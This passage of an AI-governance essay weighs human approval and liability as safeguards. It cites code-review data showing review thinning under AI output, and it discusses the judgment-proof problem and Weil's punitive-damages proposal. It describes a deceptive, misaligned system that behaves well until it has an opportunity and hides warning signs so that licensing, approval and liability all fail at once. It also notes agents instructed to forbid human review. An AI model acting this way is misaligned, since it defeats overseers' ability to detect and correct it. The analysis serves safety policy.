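Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. An approver who knows that an auditor may ask for reasons should therefore do better than one who only clicks a button.

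#### At what volume does approval become a formality?

Programming offers the best recent evidence, because programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews and either approves or returns for corrections. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer ordered engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

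By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2. This raw ratio covers the 564 developers with enough months of data. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI. The total number of pull requests matters more for reviewers, and it grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

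| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes tripled and the share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many changes went without human review.

This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that the measure misses defects and poor maintainability. It would also miss deliberate sabotage that nobody thought to reverse.

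No single number marks the point where approval becomes a formality, but at this company the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the workload doubled, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for careful review, and to have reached it before the AI tools arrived. Reviewers may still have read some pull requests carefully before approving them without comment.

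A rise in the number of changes to review does more damage if reviewers' attention falls at the same time. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 changes, two harmful ones get through. If the volume triples and reviewers catch only half of the harmful changes, 15 get through.

Large groups of agents far exceed any such limit. The agents on OpenAI's improvised message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week. At 30 seconds each, one person would have needed nearly 15 working weeks to look through them.

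Human review is already under strain at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. Some programmers now see human review mainly as an obstacle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions from the company StrongDM to its AI agents that forbid any human review of the code.

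#### Fewer approvals, with more behind them

Aguirre asks people to make only the *key* decisions, which could keep the number manageable, but someone still has to identify them. If the AI chooses which decisions to refer to a person, the arrangement depends on the AI's honesty. It is safer to require a person's approval for fixed types of action, such as connecting to an outside network, spending money or changing the system's own monitoring. Such a rule works whatever the system's motives, but it fails against a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

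Bodkin and colleagues would have independent auditors pick an important piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without any help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Because the auditors would check only a sample of the work, the burden of auditing would grow much more slowly than the volume of work.

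This would make it risky to approve work that nobody had understood, but it wouldn't provide the missing evidence of alignment. The auditors would expect a thorough grasp of a project's design and of what the code does, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour, since the whole industry lacks that understanding.

Human approval can therefore stop visible mistakes and clearly prohibited actions, if there are few enough of them. It can't do much about a wrong answer that passes careful review, which was Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment.

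### Liability

Unlike licensing and human approval, liability doesn't require anyone to spot the problem in advance, because a court has to decide only what happened and who must pay. A developer that expects to pay also has a reason to use whatever it privately knows about its system's faults.

Aguirre would treat the creation and operation of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a category that American law already applies to things like explosives. Liability would have three features:

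- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless.
- It would be joint and several. A victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself.
- Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

The rules would cover companies that create or host a model, but not its end users. In the chapter that proposes the scheme, Aguirre argues that ordinary liability is too weak because fault is hard to trace in systems that nobody fully understands. Lawsuits take years, and the resulting fines hardly matter to large companies.

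A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability through one of five safe harbours. They cover AI that is small (in computation), weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (limited to a fixed range of tasks), passive (barely able to act without a person, even after modest modification) or guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. Credible estimates of the computation would be enough to show that an AI is small, but the other four safe harbours would require a safety case approved by an agency or an agency-accredited auditor.

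Only the last of these safe harbours might require evidence of alignment. The other four reward companies for building systems where alignment matters less, which suits an avoidance plan. But they raise the regulator's problem again, because an official has to decide whether a model is really weak or passive. Once licensing is in place, Aguirre would let a company qualify for a safe harbour by following the regulations.

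#### Harm that no company can pay for

The threat of damages deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns. The economist Steven Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm with wealth W causes a larger harm H, it pays at most W, so it has only W/H of the incentive to prevent the harm that it would have if it had to pay in full.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023 prices. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion soon after its shares began trading, enough to pay for about 98,000 deaths at the department's figure.

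| Deaths | Harm (H) | Share covered by $1.3 trillion (W/H) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $132 billion | All of it |
| 1 million | $13.2 trillion | 10% |
| 20 million, Russell's figure for COVID | $264 trillion | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | $106,000 trillion | 0.001% |

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a COVID-sized disaster by one in 10,000. It is worth $26.4 billion a year to society but, counting only avoided damages, $130 million to the company, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

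Even these figures overstate what the company could pay, because its shares would collapse after a disaster, leaving much less than $1.3 trillion to collect. A start-up worth $100 million could not pay for eight deaths, yet it might publish a model that anyone can modify. Joint and several liability would help if a wealthy cloud provider hosted the model. But three companies worth $1.3 trillion each would still cover only 1.5% of a COVID-sized disaster, and no court or defendant would remain after human extinction.

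Personal liability avoids part of the problem, because prison deters people in a way that corporate bankruptcy may not. But the penalty still doesn't grow with the harm. Aguirre would also apply it only to gross negligence or worse, so prosecutors would have to prove fault in the kind of system where he says fault is hard to trace. All forms of deterrence also depend on what executives believe, because someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero won't fear being punished for one.

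Aguirre calls liability "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks. He wants it mainly because governments could clarify the law much faster than they could build a regulator.

#### Punitive damages and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil tries to extend liability to harms that nobody could pay for. He hopes that most systems that could cause a catastrophe will cause a smaller accident first. In court, the developer would then have to pay for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

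Under Weil's method, when a smaller accident happens, a court should add to the damages the expected cost of the catastrophe divided by the chance of the smaller accident. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a COVID-sized disaster and a one-in-100 chance of a smaller accident, the expected cost of the disaster is $264 million, so the court should add $26.4 billion. A company worth $1.3 trillion could pay that. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the court would have to add $2.6 trillion, twice the company's value. The method lets liability cover much larger risks, but it still fails for the most dangerous systems because their developers couldn't pay.

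Weil's proposal also faces legal and practical objections. Judges would need an estimate of catastrophic risk, which regulators can't produce reliably either. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident killed ten people, the actual damages would be $132 million at the department's figure, and the punitive award would be 200 times that. But the court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, so the idea isn't hopeless.

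The most important objection here is that Weil's method needs a smaller accident to reveal the danger before a catastrophe. A careless system will probably cause one, but a misaligned system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise may not. Its developer would then pay nothing before the catastrophe and could pay almost nothing after it.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has to set a price before anything goes wrong, so it would have reason to inspect a developer's precautions and charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. They also have limited money to pay claims. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that scholars look to nuclear liability law as a model. US law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a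 shared fund, but it also caps their liability. The cap helped make nuclear power insurable by leaving the largest losses with the public, and those are the losses an AI scheme would most need to cover.

#### Will developers still report their mistakes?

Strict liability could make companies more secretive. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from liability and have an independent authority investigate incidents, as in aviation. Pilots and airlines report more when a report can't be used to punish them.

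Liability can discourage companies from reporting incidents, but strict liability does so less than negligence rules. Under strict liability a company owes the same amount whether or not it was careless, so admitting a mistake costs it less. It still has a motive to hide that its system caused the harm, and its executives have a motive to hide gross negligence. A law could bar incident reports as evidence in court while still letting victims sue if they can prove the harm from other evidence.

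Liability works well for harm that is frequent, visible and small enough that the company can afford to compensate for it, whatever the cause. It works badly for rare disasters whose damages exceed the company's wealth, and for damage that nobody can trace to a particular system.

### Would using all three be enough?

An avoidance plan can combine licensing, human approval and liability, and together they could be a strong protection against ordinary failures. If each failed to prevent one dangerous fault in ten, independently of the others, only one in 1,000 would get past all three.

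It is doubtful that licensing, human approval and liability would fail independently if a capable system hid its aims. The regulator needs a bad test result, the approver needs a suspicious output, and the court needs an earlier accident if damages are to deter a catastrophe. A system that concealed these warning signs could defeat all three safeguards at once, much as one flood can disable both of a reactor's pumps. Adding more regulators or approvers wouldn't prevent this.

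Measures that limit what a system can reach don't depend on evidence about its alignment. For example, a licence could require that a system run without an outside connection, and a regulator can inspect the network cables without judging the system's motives. But the more a customer wants the system to do in the world, the more outside connections the regulator has to allow.
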